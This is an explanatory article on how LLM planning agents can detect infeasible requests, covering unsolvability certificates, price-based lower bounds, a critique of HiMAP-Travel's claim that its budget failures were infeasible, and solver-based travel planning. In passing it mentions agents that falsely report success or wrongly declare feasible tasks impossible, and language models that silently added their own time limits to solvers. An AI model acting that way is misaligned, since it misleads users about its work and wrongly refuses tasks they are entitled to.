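# Detecting infeasible requests early in language-model planning, and the cost of finding out after search

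## What it means for a planning request to be infeasible

A planning agent is a program that turns a request into a sequence of actions, such as booking a trip or assigning jobs to machines. Many newer agents are built around a large language model. A request is infeasible if no plan can satisfy it given the stated constraints and the available data and actions. For example, the cheapest option may exceed the budget, a necessary tool may be missing, or the constraints may contradict each other. An agent that doesn't detect the problem will use up its allotted search without finding a plan, and may then falsely report success.

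Such an agent typically works in four stages. The language model reads the request and identifies the goal and the constraints. It then calls tools, such as a flight search, to gather data. Next, either the language model or separate planning software searches for a plan. Finally, the agent checks the plan against the constraints. Infeasibility can be detected at any of these stages, but the computation required varies widely. The agent can detect a contradiction in the wording by reading the request, and a missing tool by reading the list of tools. It can discover that a budget is too small with a few price look-ups. Discovering infeasibility through repeated failed searches takes much more computation. "Early" detection therefore means detection before the search, which may still take some reading and a few tool calls.

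### Tasks, plans and constraints

Research on automated planning dates back to the 1960s and provides exact definitions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a planning task is a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state, and G the set of goal states. The function γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a state. If γ(s, a) has no value, action a is not applicable in state s. For example, a traveller in London cannot board a plane in Paris. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action is applicable in the state where it is taken and the final state is in G.

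Requests in ordinary language usually add constraints on the whole plan, which a valid plan must also meet. For example, a budget B requires that cost(a₁) + … + cost(a_T) ≤ B for a plan with T actions.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard language for stating planning tasks. A PDDL description has a domain file, with the types of objects and the available actions, and a task file, with the concrete objects, the initial state and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris that has to deliver a package to London. The precondition of the action "drive" is that the truck is in the first city and a connection to the second exists. The effect of driving from Paris to London is to delete the fact that the truck is in Paris and add the fact that it is in London. A state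 is a set of facts, and applying action a in state s gives the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) and add(a) are the sets of facts that a deletes and adds.

A small change can make a solvable task infeasible. To produce such tasks, Miro-Lopez-Feliu's team removed the only truck in a destination city, lowered a server's capacity below its required load, and asked for a tower of blocks in a circular order. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg, 2013) describes a robot facing two locked rooms, each of which holds the key to the other. There is a spare key to one room, but a robot that fetches it cannot get back to that room.

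### Four ways for an attempt to end

An attempt to plan can end in four ways, only two of which establish whether a plan exists. *Exit Codes*, part of the documentation for the widely used planner Fast Downward, lists separate numbers for most of the four.

| How the attempt ends | What follows about the request | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that passes the check | Feasible | 0 |
| A proof that no plan exists | Infeasible | 11 |
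| The search stops without a plan | Undecided | 12, or 22 (memory) and 23 (time) |
| The language model merely states that no plan exists | Undecided | none |

When an agent or solver ends without a plan, that is a search failure, which does not by itself show that no plan exists. People easily confuse the two, partly because software can describe both in the same words. Trappmann (2021), in *Newbe question about searches*, was using Fast Downward on a sliding-block puzzle that he knew had solutions of under 80 steps. His best plan had 112 steps, and several searches ended with the message "Completely explored state space -- no solution!" Malte Helmert, the planner's original author, replied that the message showed only that the method used could not find a better plan. It is a proof only for configurations that guarantee optimal plans. The exit code does not settle whether a plan exists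 either, since only one of the planner's search algorithms currently uses code 11, the code for an unsolvable task. Code 12 can come from an exhaustive search or from one that skipped most of the possibilities, so the user has to know which kind was running.

A solver is sound if every verdict it returns is right, and complete if it reaches a verdict on every problem given enough time. Language models offer neither guarantee, even where they plan well. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 competition-style tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234. But in one of the eight domains, Gemini solved only 36 of 45 tasks. All three classical planners solved all 45, so the nine that Gemini failed were feasible.

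Repeating a failed search helps less than one might expect. Language models sample their actions, so a search that relies on them is stochastic (partly random), and repeated runs can end differently. Suppose, hypothetically, that a single run has a 5% chance of finding an existing plan. Twenty independent runs then all fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. More runs lower this probability but never to zero. If the model tends to miss the type of plan that the task needs, the runs are not independent and may all fail for the same reason.

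A bare statement that no plan exists may well be true, but it is only as credible as the past record of whoever makes it. Ordinary planners have the same problem. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) reports that the first international competition for proving tasks unsolvable had no tool for checking such answers. To discourage guessing, the organisers instead disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported a task there as unsolvable.

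### Ruling out every plan

The competition needed a penalty because feasibility and infeasibility are different kinds of claim. A request is feasible if at least one plan π is valid, and infeasible if every π fails, including plans that nobody has thought of. Anyone can check a plan by going through its steps. Proving infeasibility requires a certificate of infeasibility, which is checkable evidence that rules out every plan for a stated model of the task. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that a plan is usually short and is its own certificate. Certificates of unsolvability can grow exponentially with the size of the task in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal. Listing the states does not avoid this problem, because 50 facts that may each be true or false already allow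 about 10¹⁵ states.

Eriksson and colleagues found a form of certificate that is often much more compact. It is a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. If such a set exists, no sequence of actions can reach the goal. Every infeasible task has such a certificate, because the set of all states reachable from its initial state meets these conditions. In the example of the two locked rooms without the spare key, suppose the goal is to stand in one of the rooms. The states in which the robot is outside and both keys are inside form a certificate. A logical formula can describe such a set without listing its members, and for suitable types of formula a program can check the three conditions in polynomial time.

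A much simpler argument is often enough to show that a request is infeasible. Suppose someone asks for a three-day trip with a budget of $900. The cheapest flight out costs $320, the cheapest flight back $300, and the cheapest two nights in a hotel $320. Even with free meals the trip costs $940, so the request is infeasible. If the agent has 20 flights out, 20 flights back and 50 hotels on its list, it can rule out all 20,000 combinations by adding the three minimum prices.

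The sum is a valid lower bound because it comes from a relaxation, an easier version of the problem with some constraints dropped. This one leaves out meals and ignores whether the cheapest hotel has a room on the dates of the cheapest flights. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original problem, but a solution to the relaxation doesn't guarantee a solution to the original. With a budget of $960, the bound of $940 leaves $20 for three days of food, which may or may not be enough, so the agent has to look up meal prices or start searching.

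The same bound can serve as a formal certificate. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* describes checkable certificates that no plan costs less than a given amount.

In that 2025 paper, the certificate is a condition on pairs of a state and the money spent so far. The condition must hold at the start, when nothing has been spent, and every applicable action must preserve it. If it also excludes every goal state with a cost below the bound, no plan under the bound exists. For the trip, the condition can be that the money spent is at least the sum of the minimum prices of everything booked so far. Each booking preserves this condition, which implies a cost of at least $940 once both flights and the hotel are booked.

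The $900 trip is infeasible under optimal allocation, meaning that even the cheapest possible plan breaks a constraint, however the traveller divides the money. But agents often overspend on feasible requests too. If the cheapest meals cost $60, the cheapest complete trip costs $1,000, which fits a budget of $1,100. An agent that starts by booking a $450 outbound flight has $650 left, but the return flight, hotel and meals cost at least $680. HiMAP-Travel, a travel-planning system covered in its own section below, shows how easily repeated failures can be mistaken for infeasibility.

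A proof can also show the user what to change. The flight out, the flight back, the two nights and the $900 limit form an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be met even without the rest of the request. Dropping any one of these four would remove this particular conflict, but dropping another constraint, such as a wish for vegetarian restaurants, would not.

Relaxation also works where there are no prices to add up. Bäckström and colleagues describe a task by variables, such as the position of a truck, and project it onto a few of them, ignoring the rest. If the projected task has no plan, the original has none either. Their algorithm tries all subsets of up to k variables. With n variables, m actions and at most d values per variable, the work of checking the subsets of size k grows as C(n, k) · d²ᵏ · m, where C(n, k) is the number of those subsets. This is practical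 for small k, and they recommended running the check before the planner starts.

In their experiment, the check recognised all six infeasible test tasks within 30 minutes each, though one required k = 7. The ordinary planners of the time recognised only one of the six. One task they missed required a truck with room for a single package to take two packages down a one-way road, and the check found it infeasible in 106 milliseconds. The researchers had picked or written the six tasks and called the set small and probably biased. The method is also incomplete, as the price bound is at $960, because a conflict may involve more variables than the check covers at once.

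### Proofs and the model of the task

Every proof of infeasibility depends on a model of the task, meaning the formal description or table of data it starts from. If the flight search returned only its first page of results and the second page had a flight out for $250, the true lower bound for the trip is $870. The proof then does not show that the trip is infeasible, even though its addition was correct.

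If an agent's model of the task omits a constraint, the model is easier to satisfy than the real task, so a proof of infeasibility is still valid, but a plan may not work. If the model omits an option, such as a cheaper flight, any plan the agent finds will still work, but a proof of infeasibility may be wrong. An agent that wants to decline safely therefore has to be most careful that its data includes every option.

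Language models make errors of both types when they write the formal description themselves. According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), missing objects or incomplete initial facts in the PDDL can make an instance unsolvable. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates a request into PDDL, a planner searches for a plan, and a simulated environment tests it. All 106 test problems have plans. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, 95 runs produced a working plan, nine produced a plan that failed in the environment, and two produced well-formed PDDL for which the planner found no plan. With the weaker GLM 4.7 Flash, the planner found no plan for well-formed PDDL in 17 runs. Some of these searches may have failed because the planner had only one minute and 4 GB of memory, and the system's feedback to the language model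 distinguishes reaching such limits from unsolvability. In either case, a user who took the missing plan as proof of infeasibility would have given up on a feasible request.

A false verdict of infeasibility is also hard to trace. As Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) observe in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, an unsolvable model leaves no plan to inspect, whereas a wrong plan contains a wrong step that someone can find. Formal verification can rule out some errors. Wang and Abdulaziz used a proof assistant to verify the translation from a planning task into their solver's input, but no comparable proof covers the earlier step from the user's words to the planning task.

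### Other reasons not to act

An infeasible request differs from an underspecified one, which leaves open what the user wants. "Book me a room in Lyon" without a date may have hundreds of valid plans, and the sensible response is to ask for the date. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of when language models hold back, accepts a clarifying question as the right response to an underspecified query. An infeasible request also differs from a forbidden one, for which a plan may well exist but the agent should not carry it out. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight situations in which an agent should not go ahead. Conflicting constraints and insufficient tools make a request infeasible, while a missing parameter or an ambiguous action makes it underspecified. The paper treats the refusal of malicious goals as a separate subject. An infeasible request can become feasible during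 a conversation, as when the user raises the budget for the trip to $1,100.

Abstention means declining to attempt or complete a task and saying so. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, an agent that silently stops halfway has not abstained. False continuation is carrying on with an infeasible task as if it could be done, and false abstention is declaring a feasible task impossible. An agent that always declines never commits false continuation but is useless, so a fair test needs both feasible and infeasible tasks.

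Without a proof, the agent has to estimate its chance of success. The agent is well calibrated if its estimates match its actual success rates. For example, it should complete about eight in ten of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. An estimate can be low because the task is impossible, or because it is feasible but too hard for this agent. A stronger agent or a larger search budget helps only in the second case.

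## HiMAP-Travel: failures after repeated search that were read as infeasibility

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests for testing planning agents, with 1,000 of them in the test set. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a system that found valid plans for 52.65% of the test requests. In almost a third of the failures, the main problem was an itinerary that exceeded the budget, usually after two or three rounds of planning. Bui and colleagues concluded that no plan could have satisfied these requests. But two earlier systems had found valid plans for nearly all of the test requests, so in most of the failures the system must have missed a valid plan that existed.

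### The TravelPlanner benchmark

The requests are for trips within the United States that last three, five or seven days. A three-day trip goes to one city. For longer trips, the user names a state and the agent picks two or three cities in it. Every request has a budget. The harder ones come from groups of up to eight people and add constraints such as a cuisine, a room type, a house rule (for example, that the room must allow children under 10) or a ban on flying. The agent has six tools for searching a database of nearly four million records, most of them flights.

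There are 13 types of constraint, and a plan passes only if it meets every one that applies. Five types, including the budget, come from the request. The other eight are common-sense rules that the request does not mention, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice and staying in a room for at least the minimum number of nights its owner requires. The final pass rate is the share of requests for which the agent's plan passes. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 scored 0.6% and the other language models scored 0%.

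Xie and colleagues designed the benchmark to contain no infeasible requests. Twenty graduate students wrote plans by hand, and a plan counted only if it met all the constraints in the evaluation script. This gave each of the 1,225 requests a valid plan. The researchers then reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan, because their original rule-of-thumb budgets might have been too generous. The new budgets are tight and easy to exceed, but every request should have at least one plan that fits.

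### How HiMAP-Travel plans a trip

Many agents plan a trip day by day in a single growing text. Bui and colleagues found that such an agent loses track of the budget as search results pile up. On five-day trips, their sequential agent kept to the budget on 98% of first days but only 42% of fifth days. HiMAP-Travel instead divides the work among several agents, which all run on the same small language model, Qwen3-8B, with different instructions.

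A coordinator reads the request, chooses the cities and gives each day a type (departure, stay or return) and a suggested budget. For a trip of D days with a total budget B, the suggested budgets b₁, …, b_D must add up to at most B. They are only hints, since all the days draw on the same total.

A separate day planner then works on each day, and up to three run in parallel. Each can make 15 tool calls to find transport, a room, restaurants and attractions, and does not receive the search results for the other days. The day planners share a ledger that records the money spent so far, the venues already in the plan and the mode of transport. The ledger accepts a day planner's choice only if the total stays within B and the venue is not already in the plan. Otherwise the day planner receives an error and has to choose again. The ledger processes one commitment at a time, so two day planners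 cannot spend the same money.

A day planner can also reject its assignment. It then reports the status "infeasible", an estimated deficit in dollars and the type of problem (budget, time or availability). The system stops the other day planners, cancels the tentative bookings and sends the report to the coordinator, which starts a new round, often with a different city. There are at most three rounds, and if none succeeds, the system returns the highest-scoring failed itinerary.

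As a result, HiMAP-Travel delivered an itinerary for every test request, but almost half of the itineraries broke a constraint. It cannot decline requests, so an infeasible one would always lead to false continuation. It still did better than the sequential agent, which had the same language model, tools and training data and passed 43.98%.

### The failure table

Bui and colleagues sorted the failed test requests by the main fault in the itinerary. They also recorded how much of the budget each itinerary used and how many rounds the system needed.

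| Main fault | Requests | Share of failures | Mean budget use | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over budget | 201 | 31.6% | 107.4% | 2.8 |
| Repeated restaurant or attraction | 143 | 22.4% | 89.1% | 1.9 |
| Stay shorter than the room's minimum | 87 | 13.7% | 48.3% | 1.2 |
| Several constraints broken | 74 | 11.6% | 54.7% | 2.4 |
| Incomplete reading of the request | 63 | 9.9% | 65.2% | 1.1 |
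| Faulty data, such as misleading hotel names | 41 | 6.4% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Inconsistent transport | 28 | 4.4% | 81.3% | 1.6 |
| All failures | 637 | 100% | 78.9% | 1.9 |

The budget failures took more rounds than any other type. Bui and colleagues inferred that replanning had repaired many poor allocations, and that the remaining 31.6% represented "inherent infeasibility where ground-truth costs exceed budgets under optimal allocation". They recommended that future systems detect and abort such requests early.

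The table does not support this inference. Let C* be the lowest cost of any plan that meets all the other constraints. The request is infeasible under optimal allocation if C* > B. An itinerary that costs 1.074B and meets the other constraints shows only that C* ≤ 1.074B, which is also true of every feasible request. Finding more over-budget plans only gives more upper bounds on C*. Proving infeasibility requires a lower bound above B, such as the sum of minimum prices in the $900 trip example.

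HiMAP-Travel's tools return many of the prices that such a bound requires. In one logged example, a single traveller has $1,700 for three days in Rockford, Illinois. The only flight out costs $474, and the cheapest suitable room costs $210 a night for two nights. That makes $894, which leaves $806 for the return journey and meals. A valid lower bound must also consider driving, which costs $0.05 a kilometre in this benchmark and may be cheaper than the flight. The system had the data for this kind of calculation, but its failure table lists only what the agents spent.

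Bui and colleagues' manual review of 200 randomly sampled failures also points to the agents. Of the 68 budget failures they found, 42 occurred because the system spent too much in the first two days, and 26 because small errors in tracking the budget added up over the trip. They thought only 12 of the 200 failures might have no solution. In these, constraints conflicted, as when a large group needs more room than its budget allows.

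The over-budget itineraries averaged 107.4% of the budget, which is also puzzling because the ledger should block any commitment that goes over. The system may have returned itineraries that the ledger had rejected, or the ledger and the evaluator may have calculated costs differently. In either case, the overrun is not evidence of what the cheapest possible plan would cost.

The number of failures is uncertain too. A pass rate of 52.65% on 1,000 requests leaves about 473 failures, and the paper uses this number when it describes the sample of 200. But its full table lists 637 failures, which would mean a pass rate of 36.3%. If budget overruns made up 31.6% of 473 failures, there would be about 149 of them instead of 201.

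### How many of the requests could be infeasible

Results from other systems limit how many test requests can be infeasible. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that sends each request to a constraint solver. Its best version produced valid plans for 97.0% of the 1,000 test requests, so at most 30 can be infeasible. Even if all 30 were among HiMAP-Travel's 201 budget failures, the other 171 would be feasible. With 149 budget failures, at least 119 would be feasible.

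This assumes that both teams used the same data and scoring. HiMAP-Travel used the official evaluation program and version 1.0 of the database, but an error in the data or a change in the scoring could affect the results for individual requests.

The 30 remaining requests may be feasible too. Hao and colleagues stopped the solver after 30 minutes, and 1.3% of the 1,180 validation and test requests reached this limit. A request can also fail because the language model translates it incorrectly.

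Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) lowered the bound further in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* with a stochastic search called Mind Evolution. A language model writes complete itineraries, a program scores and gives feedback on them, and the model revises and combines the better ones over up to ten generations. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the search solved 952 of the 1,000 test requests. The researchers gave the remaining 48 to the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved 47. At most one request could be infeasible, so at least 200 of HiMAP-Travel's 201 budget failures had a valid plan.

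The 48 requests that the smaller model failed to solve are a good example of search failure. At least 47 of them were feasible, so it would have been wrong to declare them infeasible even after the search had generated up to 800 candidate itineraries for each.

These results are not a fair way to rank the two systems, because Mind Evolution received the available flights, rooms and restaurants in advance and got detailed feedback from the evaluator during the search, while HiMAP-Travel had to look up its own data with a much smaller model. But whether a request is feasible does not depend on which system finds the plan or how much help it had.

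The validation set of 180 requests allows a more direct test of the day planners' judgement. Bui and colleagues report that all the day planners accepted their assignments in the first round for 111 requests, in the second for 51 and in the third for 14. For the other four, at least one day planner still rejected its assignment in the third round. Lee and colleagues solved all 180 requests, so a rule of aborting after three rejections would have produced four false abstentions and no correct ones. The acceptances were also unreliable, because only about 95 itineraries passed the evaluation, which means that about 80 of the 176 that the day planners accepted must have broken a constraint.

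These figures are also hard to reconcile with the claim that 201 test requests were infeasible. If day planners reject about 2% of requests in all three rounds, there should be only around 22 such cases among 1,000 test requests.

### An "infeasible" day in Baltimore

In one logged training episode, the system reported the second day of a trip as infeasible after that day's planner made ten execution errors and did not finish. The request was for a three-day trip for eight people, with a budget of $6,500 and a room that allowed children under 10. The coordinator had chosen Baltimore. The report it received listed the problem type as "availability" and the total budget deficit as $0.

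This report contained no evidence that the trip cost too much. According to Bui and colleagues, a possible cause is that the tools kept failing to find a room that met both the house rule and the budget. In the next round, the coordinator kept the same budget but chose Salisbury, a smaller city in the same state, and the day planners completed an itinerary that met all the constraints. The first round had shown, at most, that the agent could not plan the second day in Baltimore.

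Rejecting an assignment early makes sense in HiMAP-Travel because the coordinator can choose another one. During training, the day planners earned a small bonus if an execution failure or more than three errors occurred in fewer than five tool calls. With the bonus, 73.2% of infeasibility reports came within the first five calls, compared with 40.8% without it, and the average replanning round fell from 38.1 to 24.3 seconds. Most of the coordinator's changes were changes of city, and 78.7% of these succeeded.

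Aborting the whole request is a much bigger step because it leaves the other options untried. Some states in the database have 20 cities, so there are 1,140 ways to choose three for a seven-day trip. HiMAP-Travel can try at most three of these combinations in its three rounds. Unless the system has a bound that applies to the rest, its failures don't show whether one of them would work.

*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) explicitly limits the scope of such a verdict. In this travel planner, one agent proposes plans and another checks them. The checker can call a plan valid or invalid, or return "unsat", which means that no valid plan is possible with the information gathered so far and triggers another search. In one example, none of the chosen cities has a private room that allows children under 10, so an agent recommends looking in a different city. The checker is a language model,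 so its verdict is not a proof, even for the options it has seen. But a mistaken "unsat" does relatively little harm, because the system responds by collecting more data.

### What repeated failure shows

Repeated failure is still some evidence of infeasibility, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Suppose a fraction p of all requests is infeasible, and each round has a probability q of solving a feasible request. An infeasible request fails in every round. If the rounds are independent, a feasible request fails k times in a row with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The probability that a request is infeasible after k failures is then

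P(infeasible | k failures) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ᵏ).

The bound of 30 in 1,000 requests means p is at most 0.03. Let q be 0.4 for illustration. If p is 0.03, the probability that a request is infeasible after three failures is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.6³), or about 0.125. Seven out of eight requests that failed three times would still be feasible. Infeasibility would become more likely than not after seven failures and reach 95% probability after 13. With the tighter bound of one in 1,000, the probability after three failures is below 0.5%.

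Even these numbers are too high if failures are correlated within a request, so that a request that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again. Suppose that the agent solves half of the feasible requests with a success rate of 0.8 per round and can never solve the other half. The average success rate is still 0.4, but a feasible request now fails three times with probability 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.504, instead of 0.216. The probability of infeasibility after three failures is only about 5.8%, and further rounds hardly change it. Three failures are enough to rule out nearly all the easy requests, but more failures don't distinguish an infeasible request from a feasible one that the agent can't solve.

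The same holds for other distributions of q across feasible requests. Because (1 − q)ᵏ is convex in q, its average is at least its value at the average q. The simple formula therefore overstates the evidence of infeasibility whenever some feasible requests are harder for the agent than others.

Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a single attempt at each of 180 validation requests, and it solved 10 (5.6%). They then allowed up to 800 independent attempts per request, and 80 requests remained unsolved. If every attempt had a 5.6% chance of success, the probability of failing 800 times in a row would be about 10⁻²⁰, so no request should have remained unsolved. Mind Evolution later showed that all 80 were feasible.

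They suspect that the failures came from the common-sense constraints, which the prompt does not state. A model that is not given a rule can break it in all 800 attempts. Mind Evolution avoids this because the evaluator's feedback identifies the broken rule.

If 44% of feasible requests remain unsolved after 800 attempts and 3% of all requests are infeasible, then by Bayes' rule an unsolved request has only about a 6.5% chance of being infeasible. Under the simple formula, it would have seemed almost certainly infeasible.

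HiMAP-Travel's rounds are also likely to be correlated, since the same model fills every role in every round. For example, its day planners do not check how many nights of the trip remain, so they can repeatedly make the same mistake about minimum stays. But the coordinator does learn from the reports. Among the validation requests that reached each round, the share in which all day planners accepted their assignments rose from 61.7% in the first round to 73.9% in the second and 77.8% in the third. If feedback makes later rounds more likely to succeed, a failure in a later round is somewhat stronger evidence of infeasibility than one in the first. Only testing the agent on requests whose feasibility is already known can show how these two effects balance out.

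### Budgets below the lowest possible cost

TravelPlanner is poorly suited to such a test because it has few infeasible requests, if any. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a travel benchmark with 533 feasible and 267 infeasible tasks. They generated the database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars themselves, so they know every option and every price. The infeasible tasks fall into three groups of 89. In the first, the user insists on a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist in any of the required cities. In the second, the user requires a direct flight that nobody operates. In the third, the budget is below the lowest possible cost of the trip.

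The low-budget tasks are infeasible under optimal allocation, which is also what Bui and colleagues concluded about their 201 budget failures. Qi and colleagues created these tasks by calculating costs with the evaluator's rules and setting the budget below the minimum. They then used the evaluator to derive the cause of infeasibility again from the task and the database, and kept only the tasks for which the result matched the intended label.

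A task that fails repeatedly is more likely to be infeasible in this setting, because a third of the tasks are infeasible to begin with. With the same q of 0.4 and independent rounds, three failures would raise the probability of infeasibility from 33% to about 70%. An agent that learned on this benchmark to give up after three failures would do badly on TravelPlanner, where most of the requests it rejected would be feasible.

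GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both much better at identifying infeasible tasks than at planning feasible ones. An agent gets credit for an infeasible task only if it declines and names the correct cause. With a limit of 15 tool calls per task, GPT-5.6 did so in 97.0% of cases, but it produced a fully correct plan for only 46.2% of the feasible tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 91.0% on the infeasible tasks and 4.9% on the feasible ones. Part of the reason is that a plan must also meet needs the traveller has not stated, such as facilities for children, whereas an obstacle such as a missing hotel may show up as an empty search result.

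These scores do not show how the agents judged the budget. An agent can find that the minimum prices add up to more than the budget, or it can overspend a few times and guess that the budget is too low. If the task is infeasible, both methods earn full credit. The difference would show up on feasible tasks, particularly those with a tight budget, where an agent that guessed would wrongly abstain.

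## A travel planner that uses a solver to prove a request unsatisfiable

A constraint solver can prove that a budget is too low, which an agent's overspending a few times does not establish. Hao and colleagues applied a solver to TravelPlanner in a 2024 paper, revised in 2025. In their system, a language model translates the request into formal constraints, and the solver Z3 searches for a plan that meets them all. If no such plan exists, Z3 returns a set of conflicting constraints, which the language model uses to suggest a change to the request.

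### From a request to constraints

Z3 is a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An ordinary satisfiability solver checks whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. An SMT solver also handles numbers, so it accepts constraints such as "the total cost is at most $900".

The language model writes instructions in plain English on nine topics: destination cities, departure dates, means of transport, flights, driving, restaurants, attractions, accommodation and budget. It then turns each instruction into Python code. For a three-day trip, one instruction sets the first journey on day 0 and the last on day 2, and the matching code fixes these two dates. The prompts contain worked examples based on three travel requests. In one version of the system, the model begins by summarising the request in JSON, with fixed fields for items such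 as the dates and the room type.

When the code runs, it calls the search tools and passes the available options and the constraints to Z3. Z3, not the language model, chooses the bookings. It must satisfy the constraints for all days together, so it cannot return a plan that spends too much on the first days and leaves too little for the rest.

The $900 trip makes a small example. Let f, r, h and m be the costs of the flight out, the return flight, the hotel and the meals, none of which can be negative. With two options of each kind instead of the full list, the constraints are:

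| Label | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Flight out | f = 320 or f = 450 |
| Flight back | r = 300 or r = 380 |
| Two hotel nights | h = 320 or h = 400 |
| Budget | f + r + h + m ≤ 900 |
| Vegetarian restaurants | v = true |

Z3 returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable. It can also return the unsatisfiable core, which consists of the first four labels.

A solver's core may include constraints that are not needed for the conflict. One can shrink the core by removing each constraint in turn and leaving it out if the others still conflict. Without the flight back, for example, the trip can cost as little as $640, which resolves the conflict, so this constraint has to stay in the core. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), which looks for contradictions between a language model's answers, uses deletion to approximate a core when the solver does not supply one.

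Hao and colleagues' code gives each constraint a readable label, such as "driving is possible for transportation 1", so the language model can interpret the unsatisfiable core. But a core may cover only part of the request. For a five-day trip to two cities in a state, the code sets up a separate Z3 problem for each ordered pair of cities, which makes 380 problems for a state with 20 cities. Solving one of them is enough to produce a plan, but proving the request infeasible requires showing that all 380 are unsatisfiable. The system first tries cities with transport links to the traveller's home, which helps it find a plan sooner but does not shorten a proof that none exists.

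The travel planner relies on Z3's verdict directly, and a core is also not a proof that someone else can check step by step. Some satisfiability solvers do produce such proofs. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), language models rewrite parts of a solver, and each "unsat" verdict must come with a proof file. If a separate program rejects the file, the researchers discard the modified solver.

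### Pass rates, running time and timeouts

On TravelPlanner, the system did far better than language models that planned on their own. GPT-4 passed 4.4% of the test requests even with all the travel data in its prompt. With the solver, the pass rates were:

| Language model | Validation | Validation, JSON step | Test | Test, JSON step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.3% | 98.9% | 90.2% | 97.0% |
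| Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% | not tested |
| Mistral-Large | 66.7% | 84.4% | 67.8% | not tested |

All three versions use Z3, so the differences between them come mainly from the quality of the translation.

The method is slow for a check that would ideally come before planning. With GPT-4 and the JSON step, the language model cost an average of $0.74 per validation request. Requests that ended in a delivered plan took 245.66 seconds on average, including 166.66 seconds for the language model to write code and 38.39 seconds for Z3. For a request like the $900 trip, adding up three minimum prices is much cheaper. A solver is more useful when several rules conflict at once, such as a minimum stay, a house rule and a budget.

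A timeout does not prove that a request is infeasible. Among the 1.3% of requests that reached the 30-minute limit, one was in the validation set. It must have been feasible, because Mind Evolution later solved every request in that set.

The user also needs to know if the solver timed out. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote solvers for 100 combinatorial problems. The models often added their own time limits, which would have ended the search early without notice, so the researchers had to forbid this.

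The average of 38.39 seconds covers only requests for which Z3 found a plan. The paper's runtime appendix does not report how long Z3 took to prove requests unsatisfiable, which matters most for early detection. Those proofs could be much faster, for example when a city has no flights and the contradiction is immediate, or much slower, because Z3 has to rule out every combination of cities.

### How a translation error creates a false proof

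If the translation is stricter than the user's request, Z3 may prove it unsatisfiable although the request is feasible.

This happened with Mistral-Large when users asked for "no shared room". The model required every accommodation to have the type "not shared room", when it should have excluded shared rooms. That type does not exist in the database, so the translated request had no solution. The system failed to deliver a plan for 15.0% of the requests, and this mistake caused just over half of those failures (7.8% of requests).

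GPT-4 with the JSON step produced no false verdicts of infeasibility on the validation set. It delivered a plan for 179 of the 180 requests, and the other one timed out.

A contradiction can also come from the way the model sets up the variables. In one of Hao and colleagues' other tests, a warehouse robot starts at station 0, visits n stations to complete n tasks, and returns to station 0. In four of 25 cases, GPT-4o created variables for only the n stops in between, but also required the first and last of them to be station 0. These constraints contradicted each other, so the system delivered no plan. An unsatisfiable core can help expose such errors because it may contain a rule that the user never stated.

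*NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) reports similar errors in a system that translates short descriptions into PDDL. GPT-4 first defines the types of objects and the actions, then the initial state and the goal, and a classical planner searches for a plan. The system solved 10 of 15 tasks. In two of the five failures, both household tasks, it returned "No plan found" although the tasks had solutions. GPT-4 had not used some necessary predicates in one description and had referred to an earlier draft in the other.

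Gestrin and colleagues count these two outputs as an advantage because the system reported a failure instead of returning an invalid plan. But a user could easily mistake the message for a conclusion about the real task.

In the other three failures, the system returned invalid plans, but it had also described the actions incorrectly. In a task about changing tyres, for instance, it listed a jack as a requirement for lowering the car, when lowering the car should have made the jack available again. According to Gestrin and colleagues, if GPT-4 had described the initial state and goal correctly, the planner would have returned "No plan found" in these cases too, even though the tasks were solvable.

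The solver's verdict is weak evidence that the translation is right. In an example from *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), reversing a "greater than" sign changes the formula's meaning but leaves it satisfiable, so a test that checks only the verdict cannot distinguish the two versions.

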